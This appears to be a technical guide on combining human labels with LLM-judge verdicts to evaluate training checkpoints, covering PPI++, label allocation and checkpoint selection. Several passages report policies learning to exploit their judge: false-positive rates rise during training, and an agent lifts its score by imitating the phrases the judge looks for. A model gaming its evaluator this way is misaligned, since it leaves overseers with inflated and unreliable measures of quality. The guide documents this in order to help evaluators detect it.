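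With very few labels, a team may prefer an estimator that is slightly biased but varies less. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use maximum likelihood but restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range. If the judge has recognised 40 of 50 responses that people labelled as failures, the method restricts the judge's sensitivity to roughly 0.72 to 0.85. These ranges are 75% intervals calculated from the same human labels, so they will sometimes exclude the true value, which biases the estimate.

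The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The largest gains came with the fewest labels. A 9% reduction is roughly equivalent to adding five labels to a sample of 50. Those five labels would cost $25 with ordinary raters but more than $400 with specialists at $83 per comparison.

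### How many comparisons people should label

PPI and PPI++ take the numbers of human labels and judge verdicts as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the best ratio from their prices. The judge grades every comparison, a person also labels a randomly chosen share of them, and the share that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget is

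√[ (c_g / c_h) · MSE / (Var(H) − MSE) ]

Here c_g is the price of a judge verdict and c_h is the price of a human label. MSE is the judge's mean squared error, the average of (H − G)². Var(H) is the variance of the human verdicts, which measures how hard they would be to predict without a judge. Var(H) − MSE is the part of that variance that the judge's verdicts explain.

People should label a larger share of comparisons when the judge is expensive, because each extra judged comparison uses more of the budget, and when it is inaccurate, because its average needs more correction. If the MSE is at least c_h/(c_h + c_g) times Var(H), the judge isn't worth using and people should label everything. At the running example's prices, that happens when the MSE reaches about 0.2495, which is almost all of the variance.

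For evenly matched models, Var(H) is 0.25. The judge's verdicts are wrong 20% of the time, and each error has a squared size of 1, so MSE is 0.20. The price ratio is 0.01/5, or 0.002. The formula gives

√(0.002 × 0.20 / 0.05) ≈ 0.09

so people should label about 9% of the comparisons.

The team can do better by converting the verdicts into calibrated probabilities. When the judge prefers the new model, people agree 80% of the time, so the team records 0.8 instead of 1. When the judge prefers the old model, it records 0.2 instead of 0. The squared error is now 0.2² in 80% of cases and 0.8² in the other 20%, for an average of 0.16. The best share for people to label falls to

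√(0.002 × 0.16 / 0.09) ≈ 0.06

This adjustment has the same effect as setting λ to 0.6 in PPI++. The table compares the three ways of matching the precision of 785 human comparisons.

| | People only | With raw verdicts | With calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons graded by the judge | 0 | 7,180 | 8,710 |
| Share labelled by people | 100% | 9% | 6% |
| Human labels | 785 | 642 | 519 |
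| Total cost | $3,925 | $3,280 | $2,680 |
| Saving | – | 16% | 32% |

The team still needs two thirds as many human labels as before, so sending only 6% of comparisons to people cuts the cost by much less than 94%. The share is that small because the judge grades thousands of extra comparisons to make the human labels more informative.

These figures assume that extra prompts are free. A team that has to write its prompts or keep them out of the training data may not have 8,710. It can use fewer if people label more than the best share of comparisons, and a moderate increase gives up little of the saving. If people label 12%, twice the best share, the team needs about 4,470 prompts and still saves about 31%. If they label 20%, it needs about 2,800 prompts and saves 28%. With only 1,000 prompts, people would have to label 700 of them, and the saving would be about 11%.

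The formula also requires numbers that the team doesn't know at the start. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried two ways of estimating them. In the first, they used a related dataset with labels from the expensive rater. In the second, the expensive rater labeled the first 200 comparisons. They used those labels to calibrate the judge and choose the sampling rate, and then had the rater label only a share of the remaining comparisons. The final estimate combines the results from the first 200 comparisons and the rest, and gives more weight to the more precise result.

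In the running example, labelling the first 200 comparisons costs $1,000. Those labels still count towards the win rate, but the judge doesn't make them more informative. Reaching the precision of 785 human comparisons would then cost about $3,000, so the saving would fall from 32% to 24%. A team that already has labels on similar responses can use them to choose the sampling rate and avoid most of this loss. A poorly chosen rate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the correction still comes from fresh random labels.

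### Sending uncertain comparisons to people

Human labels are more useful on comparisons where the judge is likely to be wrong. The active rule in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* therefore gives each comparison x its own chance of going to a person:

π(x) = min(γ · √u(x), 1)

The uncertainty u(x) is the judge's expected squared error on comparison x. If G is a well-calibrated probability, u(x) equals G(1 − G), which is highest at G = 0.5 and falls to zero as G approaches 0 or 1. The constant γ depends on the prices and on how much of the human variance the judge explains. People label every comparison whose uncertainty is above a threshold, which the team finds by trying a range of values.

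Choosing uncertain comparisons more often makes the labelled sample unrepresentative, so the estimator has to compensate. For a comparison that a person has labelled, it uses

G + (H − G) / π(x)

and for every other comparison it uses G alone. The average of these values is the estimate. If a comparison had a 5% chance of going to a person, its correction counts 20 times, because it stands in for about 20 similar comparisons, of which people labelled only one. The estimate is unbiased as long as every comparison has some chance of selection. A team that never checks the judge's confident verdicts has no way to correct errors among them.

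Suppose the judge's confidence in its verdicts is 90% on half of the comparisons and 70% on the other half, and that both figures are accurate. The uncertainties are 0.09 and 0.21. The active rule sends 4.2% of the first half and 6.5% of the second half to people. Reaching the precision of 785 human comparisons costs about $2,430, compared with $2,530 when people label the same share of both halves. The active rule saves only $100 because the judge's reliability doesn't vary much between the two halves.

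The rule also relies on the judge's confidence, which can be misplaced. With the same γ, a verdict with 99% judge confidence has only a 1.4% chance of a human check, and any correction to it would get a weight of about 70. A policy that has learned to exploit the judge may produce many confident errors. The estimate remains unbiased, but it can swing widely depending on how many of these errors are in the labelled sample. Setting a minimum chance of selection, such as 4%, limits the swings and costs little when the best average rate is only about 6%.

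Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both sampling rules on Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The cheap rater was Gemma 3 4B, a small model they had trained to predict the expensive rater's verdicts on other pairs of models. The expensive rater was also a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and its verdict was the majority of ten evaluations, five with the responses in each order. When they took the settings from those other pairs, the active rule needed only about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater would have needed alone.

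A team using human raters would probably save less than that 60%. A majority of ten model verdicts varies less than a single human rating, and the cheap rater had been trained to predict that particular majority. The 60% figure is also for a root mean squared error of five percentage points, which the expensive rater alone can reach with at most 100 labels. An evaluation with 785 human comparisons is more precise, with an error of 1.8 points, though the savings grew when the researchers required more precision.

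They also tried a deliberately favourable version of the data, keeping only the quarter of comparisons on which Gemma was most certain and the quarter on which it was least certain. On this data, the active rule had a much larger advantage over the fixed rate and needed about half the budget that using the expensive rater alone would require.

A separate test did use human labels, from a question-answering dataset called AQA in which people had judged whether each answer was both correct and supported by its source document. An 11-billion-parameter model predicted their verdicts. After 200 initial labels, both rules gave more precise estimates than human labels alone for the same additional budget. The active rule was only slightly better than the fixed rate, because the model's estimated uncertainty varied little. A version of the active rule that used the judge's true errors often did much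 better, so poor uncertainty estimates seem to be a large part of the problem. For an ordinary win rate, a fixed rate gives most of the saving and is simpler to run.

### Why the savings have a limit

Adding more judge verdicts eventually stops helping, because the human labels still have to measure the judge's bias. Dorner and colleagues proved that, with random sampling and either-or verdicts, no unbiased method can make a human label worth more than

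1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. PPI++ reaches this limit when the number of judge verdicts is very large. If ρ² is 0.5, for example, each human label is worth two, and the team needs half as many.

Their main theorem shows that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 when the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the share of the graded model's responses that people would accept. A judge can then save at most half of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives.

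For example, suppose people would accept 900 of a model's 1,000 responses and reject 100. A judge whose agreement rate is no higher than the model's score of 90% makes at least 100 errors, as many as there are bad responses. With exactly 100 errors, the judge is most informative if it rejects all 100 bad responses and 100 good ones. Only half of the responses it rejects are then bad, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If bad responses become rarer and the judge still makes as many errors as there are bad responses, ρ² approaches 0.5 but never exceeds it.

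High agreement doesn't guarantee even this much. A judge that accepts 90% of those 1,000 responses at random agrees with people 82% of the time and gets the average score exactly right. But its verdicts don't correlate with the human ones, so they save no labels. The team can't use the average either, because it would need human labels to know that it was correct.

Dorner and colleagues found that savings in practice were often well below half. When GPT-4 judged models on MT-Bench, the upper limit on a human label's worth was close to two labels in some cases and lower in others. On MMLU, the limit exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using probabilities instead of binary verdicts helped, and with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, a label was worth slightly more than two for a model five points less accurate. In the earlier studies they reviewed, combining human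 labels with a judge rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50% and never doubled it.

The factor-of-two limit does not apply when the judge makes fewer errors than the model it grades. If it makes half as many, the limit rises to four. A judge can make fewer errors than the model when a strong judge grades an older or smaller model, when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when the team has enough data to train a specialised judge. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that accept some bias, such as Shen and colleagues' method, or methods that choose which items to label. Stratified sampling, which labels different groups of items at different rates, can do somewhat better, but adding a judge to it rarely saved more than half of the labels in evaluations of leading models.

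The running example also falls outside the theorem's conditions. Its two checkpoints each have a win rate of 50%, and the judge agrees with people 80% of the time. But the general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still applies, and with ρ² at 0.36, each human label is worth at most 1.56 labels used without the judge. For a label to be worth two, the judge would have to agree with people more than 85% of the time.

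Disagreement among the raters may make that impossible. At the 70% agreement between raters assumed earlier, differences between prompts make up only 0.10 of the total variance of 0.25. A perfect judge, whose scores exactly matched the share of people who would prefer each response, could account for those differences but not for the disagreement among people judging the same prompt. With random sampling, it would therefore save at most 40% of the human labels, only four percentage points more than the running example's judge.

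A more expensive judge is therefore a poor investment for this purpose. At $0.20 per comparison, even the perfect judge would cut the total cost by only 19%, compared with 32% for the one-cent judge with calibrated probabilities.

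## Dividing human labels among checkpoints

In the running example, buying 785 human comparisons for each of the 30 checkpoints would cost $117,750. A team could avoid most of that cost by having people label one early checkpoint and using those labels to correct the judge's scores on all the later ones. This works only while the judge keeps making the same kinds of errors at the same rates.

### Reusing labels from an earlier checkpoint

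Suppose people would rate 60% of the policy's responses as good at step 100. The judge accepts 80% of the good responses and 20% of the bad ones. By step 3,000, 58% of responses are good, and the judge accepts 30% of the bad ones because they have become more convincing. It still accepts 80% of the good ones.

| | Step 100 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good responses | 60% | 58% |
| Judge's raw acceptance rate | 56% | 59% |
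| Rogan-Gladen, with labels from step 100 | 60% | 65% |
| PPI, with labels from step 100 | 60% | 63% |
| PPI++, with labels from step 100 | 60% | 62% |
| Any of the three, with labels from the same checkpoint | 60% | 58% |

With the old labels, every method estimates an improvement when there was actually a decline. Rogan-Gladen does worst because it divides the judge's three-point rise by a Youden's J of 0.6 to get five points.

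Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for the error in a Rogan-Gladen estimate that uses another model's labels:

[θ · Δsensitivity − (1 − θ) · Δspecificity] / J

Here θ is the true share of good responses at the new checkpoint, each Δ is the new checkpoint's value minus the labelled checkpoint's, and J is the labelled checkpoint's Youden's J. In the example, specificity falls by 0.1, so the error is 0.42 × 0.1 / 0.6, or seven percentage points.

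Even a much smaller rise in the false-positive rate, just under three points, would keep the corrected score at 60%, and the team would miss the whole decline. Detecting a change that small takes about 3,200 bad responses from each checkpoint. To get that many, the team would have to label about 8,000 responses per checkpoint, at a cost of $40,000 each time.

Lee and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the judge's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled responses, because the same judge and prompt grade both. In their simulation, the Rogan-Gladen estimate remained unbiased when the share of good responses in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75% while the true share in the test set stayed at 50%. But the simulation varied only the share of good responses, and training can also make bad responses harder to recognise.

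### What happens when models share a correction

Fiedler simulated a judge comparing two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. When the judge had a J of 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, applying one model's correction to both gave a more biased comparison than using the raw scores. PPI++ remained reliable when it used human labels for both models.

He then tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Each judge read a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. An answer key supplied the true labels. For the shared correction, Fiedler used labels only from Qwen's responses, as a team might if it had already labelled its current model's responses and wanted to test a possible replacement.

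| Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in points | Biology, Mistral judge | Biology, Gemma judge | Maths, Mistral judge | Maths, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's labels only | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| PPI++, with the same number of labels split between the models | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

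In biology, the shared correction reversed the true result and increased the error in the raw scores. Its 95% intervals excluded zero in all four comparisons, so each wrong result looked statistically significant. PPI++ got the direction right in biology but exaggerated Gemma's lead. The judges' J on Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09 and 0.18, which left little information for any method to use.

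To check whether models can share labels, Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and calculating a confidence interval for the difference, ΔJ. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing. In biology, ΔJ was −0.29 with the Mistral judge and −0.35 with the Gemma judge, and both intervals excluded zero. In maths, both intervals included zero, yet the shared correction still falsely put Qwen ahead. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing labels.

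The check can miss changes in the judge because J adds sensitivity and specificity, so opposite changes cancel. Suppose a policy learns a style that makes the judge more lenient towards everything, raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% and lowering specificity from 80% to 70%. J stays at 0.6, but a score corrected with the old rates is about 17 points too high. A team should therefore compare the two rates separately. In maths with the Mistral judge, the difference in sensitivity was clearly nonzero even though ΔJ was not.

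### Evidence from checkpoints of one run

Gemma and Qwen come from different developers, so a judge's errors may differ more between them than between two checkpoints of one policy. But training against a judge pushes the policy towards responses the judge wrongly accepts.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured this change while training two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems in 12 pairings of policy and judge. The judges did not see the correct answers. Wang set each judge's threshold at the start of training so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions, then kept it fixed.

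The false-positive rate rose in all 12 pairings. With the strongest judge and the smaller policy, it rose from 16% to 47% by steps 101–150, and with a weaker judge from the same family, from 27% to 86%. Accuracy on held-out problems stayed roughly flat or fell. If the weaker judge's sensitivity had stayed at 80%, a Rogan-Gladen correction fitted at step 0 would have put the later policy's accuracy above 100%.

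These were training judges, and Wang used no KL penalty to keep the policies near their starting point. An evaluation judge that never supplies the reward should drift less, though it may share some of the training judge's errors. Training judges do not always drift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy in which the gap between a specially calibrated reward and the answer key stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

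*PromptOps* (2026) calls it judge drift when an unchanged judge loses agreement with people because the cases it sees have changed. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a routine audit to detect it:

1. Use labels from one policy to convert the judge's scores into predictions of human ratings.
2. Label a small random sample of the new policy's responses and calculate the average difference between the labels and the predictions.
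3. If the average is close to zero, keep the old calibration. If it is not, recalibrate or stop reporting absolute scores for that policy.

A test of the audit used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with reference labels from GPT-5 instead of people. A calibration fitted to one policy passed the audit for three others but failed for a deliberately unhelpful policy, which it overrated by 0.31.

Smaller errors are much harder to catch. In the example at the start of this section, a calibration from step 100 would estimate that 62% of responses were good at step 3,000, about four points too high. An audit with 50 labels would detect this error only about one time in ten, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,000 labels. Passing a small audit is therefore weak evidence that the calibration is accurate to within a few points.

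Calibrating on even a few new labels can work better than reusing an old calibration. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) moved calibrations between tasks such as mathematics, coding and summarising. A calibration fitted to another task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a simpler one fitted to 16 labels from the new task. The exact rates may not apply to human labels across checkpoints, because the study changed the task rather than training the model further, and most of its labels came from rules rather than people.

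A team should buy new labels for any checkpoint whose quality matters to a decision and use them in PPI++. Old labels are still useful for choosing the sampling rate or the weight on the judge.

### Narrowing 30 checkpoints to one

If every serious candidate needs its own labels, the team has to keep the number of candidates small. It can screen all 30 checkpoints with the judge and then use human labels for successive elimination. In each round, raters compare the remaining candidates, and the team drops those that are clearly behind.

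First, the judge compares every checkpoint with the same opponent, such as the model currently in use. With 2,000 prompts per checkpoint, this costs $600. The team then picks the checkpoints the judge rates highest, keeping them at least 300 training steps apart. Without that gap, the team might use most of its human labels on neighbouring checkpoints that are nearly identical.

The team should also include at least one checkpoint that the judge ranks low. If raters see only the checkpoints the judge ranks highest, the team can't discover that a lower-ranked one is better. A checkpoint from the middle of the run is a good choice, because overoptimisation inflates the judge's scores for later checkpoints.

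This invented example has five favourites and one low-ranked checkpoint, from step 1,200. The last two columns show win rates estimated with PPI++ from all the human labels collected so far.

| Checkpoint | Judge's win rate | After 200 human comparisons | After 400 human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3,000 | 62% | 49% | Dropped |
| Step 2,700 | 61% | 51% | Dropped |
| Step 2,400 | 60% | 55% | 53% |
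| Step 2,100 | 59% | 58% | 54% |
| Step 1,800 | 58% | 61% | 61% |
| Step 1,200 | 54% | 60% | 60% |

The team drops a checkpoint when it trails the leader by more than two standard errors of the difference. If the judge still agrees with people 80% of the time, that margin is about eight points after 200 comparisons and six after 400. The first round removes the two checkpoints the judge rated highest, and the second leaves only those from steps 1,800 and 1,200. Raters then compare these two directly on 785 new prompts. If neither wins clearly, they are probably close enough that either will do.

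The human labels cost $13,925 in total, with $6,000 spent in the first round, $4,000 in the second and $3,925 in the final. Measuring all six checkpoints against the common opponent precisely enough to detect five-point differences between them would take about 1,000 labels each, or $30,000 in total. If one checkpoint is really five points better than all the others, the first round has less than a 1% chance of removing it. Mistakes are more likely among nearly equal checkpoints, but they matter less there.

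In this example, the low-ranked checkpoint reached the final, which gives the team reason to doubt the judge's whole ranking. Labeling one or two more checkpoints from the same part of the run would be sensible. If the low-ranked checkpoint had done badly, that would have only slightly reassured the team about the others the judge rejected.

### Choosing each pair from earlier results

A team that gets ratings back quickly can choose each new comparison based on earlier ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes PP-Rank, a method that chooses comparisons this way and also uses an automated judge.

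PP-Rank gives each model one score and relates scores to win rates with the same formula that reward models use. It assigns most comparisons to pairs that seem likely to settle the ranking and the rest to pairs chosen at random. Like the active rule described earlier, it weights each human comparison by the inverse of its selection probability. It combines human and judge verdicts much as PPI++ does.

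The weighting matters because a single score per model rarely describes people's preferences perfectly. For example, model A might beat B, and B beat C, while C does better against A than those results would suggest. In an unweighted fit, the pairs with the most ratings have the most influence, so changing the sampling plan can change the ranking even when people's preferences stay the same.

Every pair also needs some minimum chance of selection. Six checkpoints form 15 pairs. If the team chooses 10% of comparisons at random, a pair that it otherwise ignores has a 0.67% chance of selection, and each comparison of that pair gets a weight of 150. Sargent and colleagues prove that a team can't reduce the minimum to zero and still estimate every pair's win rate with the usual precision, because even an excellent judge can't predict individual human choices perfectly.

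A test of PP-Rank ranked ten models using 10,000 simulated human comparisons and a judge's verdicts on another 30,000 prompts. The table shows how often each approach correctly established which model was best.

| Approach | Best model correctly established |
|---|---|
| Pairs chosen evenly, human labels only | 38% |
| Pairs chosen adaptively, human labels only | 52% |
| Pairs chosen adaptively, with judge predictions | 74% |

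In another test, comparisons concentrated on the five leading models. With PP-Rank, 90% confidence intervals contained the true difference at least 88% of the time. For the worst-covered pair, the intervals contained it 40% of the time with unweighted human labels and never with ordinary PPI++, which is designed for random samples.

A reward model generated the preferences in these tests, so real raters might be harder to predict. The ten models were separate systems rather than checkpoints of one run. At $5 each, 10,000 human comparisons would cost $50,000, and with that many, the best version still failed to establish the winner in a quarter of trials. A team that receives ratings in weekly batches can't update its choices after every vote, so eliminating checkpoints in rounds is more practical.

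### A fixed opponent or the previous checkpoint

In the elimination example, every checkpoint faced the same opponent, often called an anchor. Another common design compares each checkpoint with the one before it to see whether the latest training helped, but this can miss a long series of small declines.

Suppose each new checkpoint wins only 49% of comparisons against its predecessor. A test with 785 comparisons has about an 8% chance of finding a significant decline, so the team will usually conclude that nothing has changed. After ten such steps, the latest checkpoint would win only about 40% of comparisons against the one where the decline began, assuming the log-odds of winning add across steps.

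Adding up the ten results also adds up their errors. After 7,850 comparisons costing $39,250, the estimated total decline would typically be about 1.8 standard errors from zero, just short of significance. A single test against the original checkpoint would cost $3,925, and the estimated decline would typically be more than five standard errors from zero.

An anchor becomes less useful as the policy improves relative to it. When a checkpoint wins 90% of comparisons, most results are predictable, and detecting the same further improvement takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons as it does near 50%. At a 75% win rate, it takes only a third more than near 50%. The team could therefore choose a new anchor when the win rate passes about 75%, and compare one checkpoint with both the old and new anchors to connect the two series.

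The choice of anchor can also affect the ranking. If the anchor gives unusually short answers, a checkpoint may do well against it just by writing more. Comparing the finalists directly guards against this. It also takes a quarter as many labels as comparing them through an anchor, according to the earlier sample-size calculations. Automated judges are cheap enough to compare each checkpoint with both the anchor and the previous checkpoint, which can help locate a sudden change.

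### Why the winner needs fresh labels

The highest measured win rate among several checkpoints is probably inflated by luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are exactly as good as the anchor, and raters make 785 comparisons for each. Each measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The highest of the ten will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true rate of 50%, or 52.7%. There is also a 22% chance that at least one checkpoint appears significantly better than the anchor.

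| Equal checkpoints | Winner's average overestimate, 200 comparisons each | Winner's average overestimate, 785 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 4.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 30 | 7.2 points | 3.6 points |

These figures assume that the checkpoints' errors are independent. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces the overestimate, because the checkpoints then share some of the error, and shared error doesn't affect their ranking. Real differences in quality also reduce it, because the best checkpoint can then come first with less luck.

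To remove this bias, the team should have raters compare the winner with the anchor again on new prompts, and base its estimate on the new labels alone. Pooling them with an equal number of old labels would leave half of the bias. Reusing the old prompts would leave about 1.1 of the 2.7 points, because differences between prompts account for 40% of the variance at the rater agreement assumed earlier.

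Elimination creates the same bias, because checkpoints survive partly through good luck. In the example above, the final comparison between steps 1,800 and 1,200 uses new labels, so luck in the earlier rounds doesn't affect it. But the 61% win rate for step 1,800 comes from the same labels that kept it from being eliminated. Before using that figure in a release decision, the team should spend another $3,925 to measure the winner against the anchor.

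Choosing by judge score adds a bias that extra judge calls do not remove. Suppose the true win rates of 30 checkpoints have a standard deviation of two points, while the judge's bias varies independently from checkpoint to checkpoint with a standard deviation of three. Even with unlimited prompts, the checkpoint with the highest judge score will score about 7.4 points above the average checkpoint, but only 2.3 of those points will be real improvement and the other 5.1 judge error. The checkpoint with the highest true win rate would be 4.1 points above average, so choosing by judge score gives up nearly half of the available improvement.

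The judge's score is therefore especially likely to be too high for the checkpoint it scores highest, and a correction based on typical checkpoints will be too small for that one. The effect can be much larger when a system searches for a higher score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly revised its own behaviour in response to a judge. Its score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because it learned to imitate the phrases the judge checked for.

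Optimizing lightly against a judge may do little harm. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a model revised 40 texts through six rounds of feedback from one judge. The researchers rescored the results with fresh random seeds, to avoid rewarding lucky scores, and checked them with a judge from another family. They found no sign of moderate or large gains specific to the first judge. But fresh seeds correct only for random variation in a judge's scores, and six rounds of revision optimize against those scores much less than thousands of training steps do.

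If the winner misses the release threshold on fresh labels, the team may be tempted to test the runner-up, then the next checkpoint, until one passes. The team should decide in advance how many checkpoints it will test at most and apply the correction for multiple tests.

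## Dividing human labels among evaluation sets

People use one chat model for many kinds of tasks, and teams usually keep a separate set of test prompts for each kind. Labels cost much more for some sets than for others, because medical answers, for example, need a doctor to judge them. Dividing the labels to get the most precise overall average can leave the team knowing very little about a small, expensive set.

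### The most precise overall average

Suppose a team has $10,000 to compare a finalist checkpoint with the model in use. General chat makes up 70% of use, coding 20% and medicine 10%. A human comparison costs $5 in chat, $25 in coding and $100 in medicine. Like the running example's other figures, these are assumptions. The overall win rate is

0.7 × chat + 0.2 × coding + 0.1 × medicine

Its variance is the sum of W²S²/n over the three sets, where W is a set's weight, S is the standard deviation of single verdicts and n is the number of labels. One more label lowers the variance by about W²S²/n². If a label costs c, one more dollar lowers it by W²S²/(n²c). The best split makes this figure equal in every set, since otherwise the team could gain by moving a dollar from one set to another. That happens when n is proportional to

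W × S / √c

Cochran proves in *Sampling Techniques* (1977) that these proportions give the smallest error for a fixed cost and the lowest cost for a fixed error. When win rates are near 50%, S is about 0.5 in every set, and the rule gives the following split.

| Set | Weight | Price per label | Labels | Cost | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.7 | $5 | 878 | $4,390 | ±3.3 points |
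| Coding | 0.2 | $25 | 112 | $2,800 | ±9.3 points |
| Medicine | 0.1 | $100 | 28 | $2,800 | ±18.5 points |

This split gives the overall win rate a standard error of 1.8 points. If the team ignored prices and bought labels in proportion to weight, it would get 378, 108 and 54 labels and a standard error of 2.2 points. Reaching 1.8 points that way would cost about $14,550. The rule still works well with rough inputs, though, since spending a third of the money on each set gives a standard error only slightly above 1.8 points.

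Differences in standard deviation matter more in other kinds of survey than they do for win rates, where the standard deviation S falls only from 0.5 to 0.4 as the win rate rises from 50% to 80%. Cochran's example estimates the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. The 16 largest cities had nearly ten times the variance of the rest. Sampling 12 cities from each group gave a standard error of 1.04 million people, compared with 1.37 million when the sample was divided in proportion to the number of cities in each group.

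If the team buys labels out of proportion to use, it has to weight each area's win rate by that area's share of use. If the new model wins 56% of comparisons in chat, 50% in coding and 40% in medicine, its overall win rate is 53.2%. Pooling all 1,018 labels would give 54.9%, because chat accounts for 86% of the labels but only 70% of use.

### Minimums for sets that can block a release

With 28 labels, a measured win rate of 50% in medicine is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 32% to 68%. This uncertainty has little effect on the overall average, because medicine has a weight of only 0.1. But if a decline in medicine would be enough to stop the release, the team needs a sufficiently precise estimate for medicine itself. Cochran advises treating any subdivision that needs its own known precision as a separate population, which here means setting medicine's sample size first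 and then dividing the remaining labels among the other sets.

| Medicine labels | Chat labels | Coding labels | Margin, medicine | Margin, coding | Margin, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 878 | 112 | ±18.5 | ±9.3 | ±3.5 |
| 50 | 610 | 78 | ±13.9 | ±11.1 | ±3.8 |
| 75 | 305 | 39 | ±11.3 | ±15.7 | ±5.2 |

Increasing the medical labels from 28 to 50 makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise. Increasing them to 75 uses three quarters of the budget and still leaves a wide margin of error on the medical estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true medical win rate of 40%, the team would need 196 labels, which cost $19,600. With a budget of $10,000, the team has to find more money or ask the doctors a narrower question, such as whether an answer contains a dangerous error.

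When several sets have minimums, a team can build the allocation one label at a time. *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (Wright, 2016) describes such procedures for the US Census Bureau. Adapted to evaluation sets, the method first gives every set its minimum. It then adds each label where it reduces the variance most per dollar, skipping any set whose next label would exceed the budget.

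### Moving labels to where the judge is weak

Using an automated judge changes the best way to divide human labels, because they are then needed mainly to correct the judge's errors. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) divides the prompts into groups called strata, applies PPI++ (the tuned correction of judge scores) separately in each, and combines the results in a weighted sum. Each stratum has its own λ, the weight on the judge's verdicts, so the estimate can, for example, rely on the judge for coding prompts and almost ignore it for medical ones.

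The best number of labels for a stratum is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of H − λG, the part of the human verdict that the judge's verdict doesn't predict. Fisch and colleagues assume that every label costs the same, but dividing by √c, where c is the price of a label in that stratum, extends the rule to different prices. The table applies the extended rule to the $10,000 budget, assuming evenly matched models, symmetric judge errors and plenty of judged prompts.

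| Set | Judge's agreement with people | λ | Standard deviation of H − λG | Labels without judge | Labels with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 80% | 0.6 | 0.40 | 878 | 884 |
| Coding | 90% | 0.8 | 0.30 | 112 | 85 |
| Medicine | 60% | 0.2 | 0.49 | 28 | 35 |

Medicine gets a quarter more labels and coding gets a quarter fewer. The overall standard error falls from 1.8 points to 1.4, mostly from using the judge rather than from moving labels.

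In simulations by Fisch and colleagues, stratifying made no difference when the judge had the same bias and noise in two equal strata. When the bias differed between the strata, ordinary PPI++ was barely better than human labels alone, while the stratified version was much better. When the noise differed, moving labels to the noisier stratum helped further.

They also tested the method on real human labels for machine-written summaries, question answering and photographs of galaxies. Compared with human labels alone, PPI++ narrowed the confidence intervals by about 10% for summaries, 20% for question answering and 25% for galaxies. The stratified version narrowed them by up to 20%, 30% and 35%. On Seahorse, the summary dataset, they report that 300 human ratings with the judge gave about the same precision as 600 without it. That is probably a favourable case, since an interval 20% narrower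 matches the precision of only about 470 ratings without the judge. The strata in these tests were ten bins of similar judge scores within one dataset, so the results don't show how much a team would gain across sets as different as chat and medicine.

The rule requires the standard deviation of H − λG before any human labels have been collected. Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's stated confidence, which is risky. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of allocation on 19 question-answering systems, with 250 labels for each. It reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, and increased it for six, by up to 71.7%, compared with labelling every bin in proportion to its size.

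Two of the systems show why. For one, people gave identical verdicts throughout the five lowest-scoring bins, so moving labels out of those bins helped. For the system with the largest increase, the judge was almost certain that every answer in the top bin was good, and the rule cut that bin from 25 labels to five. But people accepted only 77% of the answers in that bin. A policy that exploits its judge could cause the same problem.

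Making the judge's probabilities less extreme before calculating the split reduced the error in 20 of 27 configurations. Measuring the disagreement directly on a pilot sample and allocating labels by that alone was worse than allocating them by judge confidence for all 19 systems. Averaging the two allocations was better than using judge confidence alone for 17 of the 19, but the usual 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

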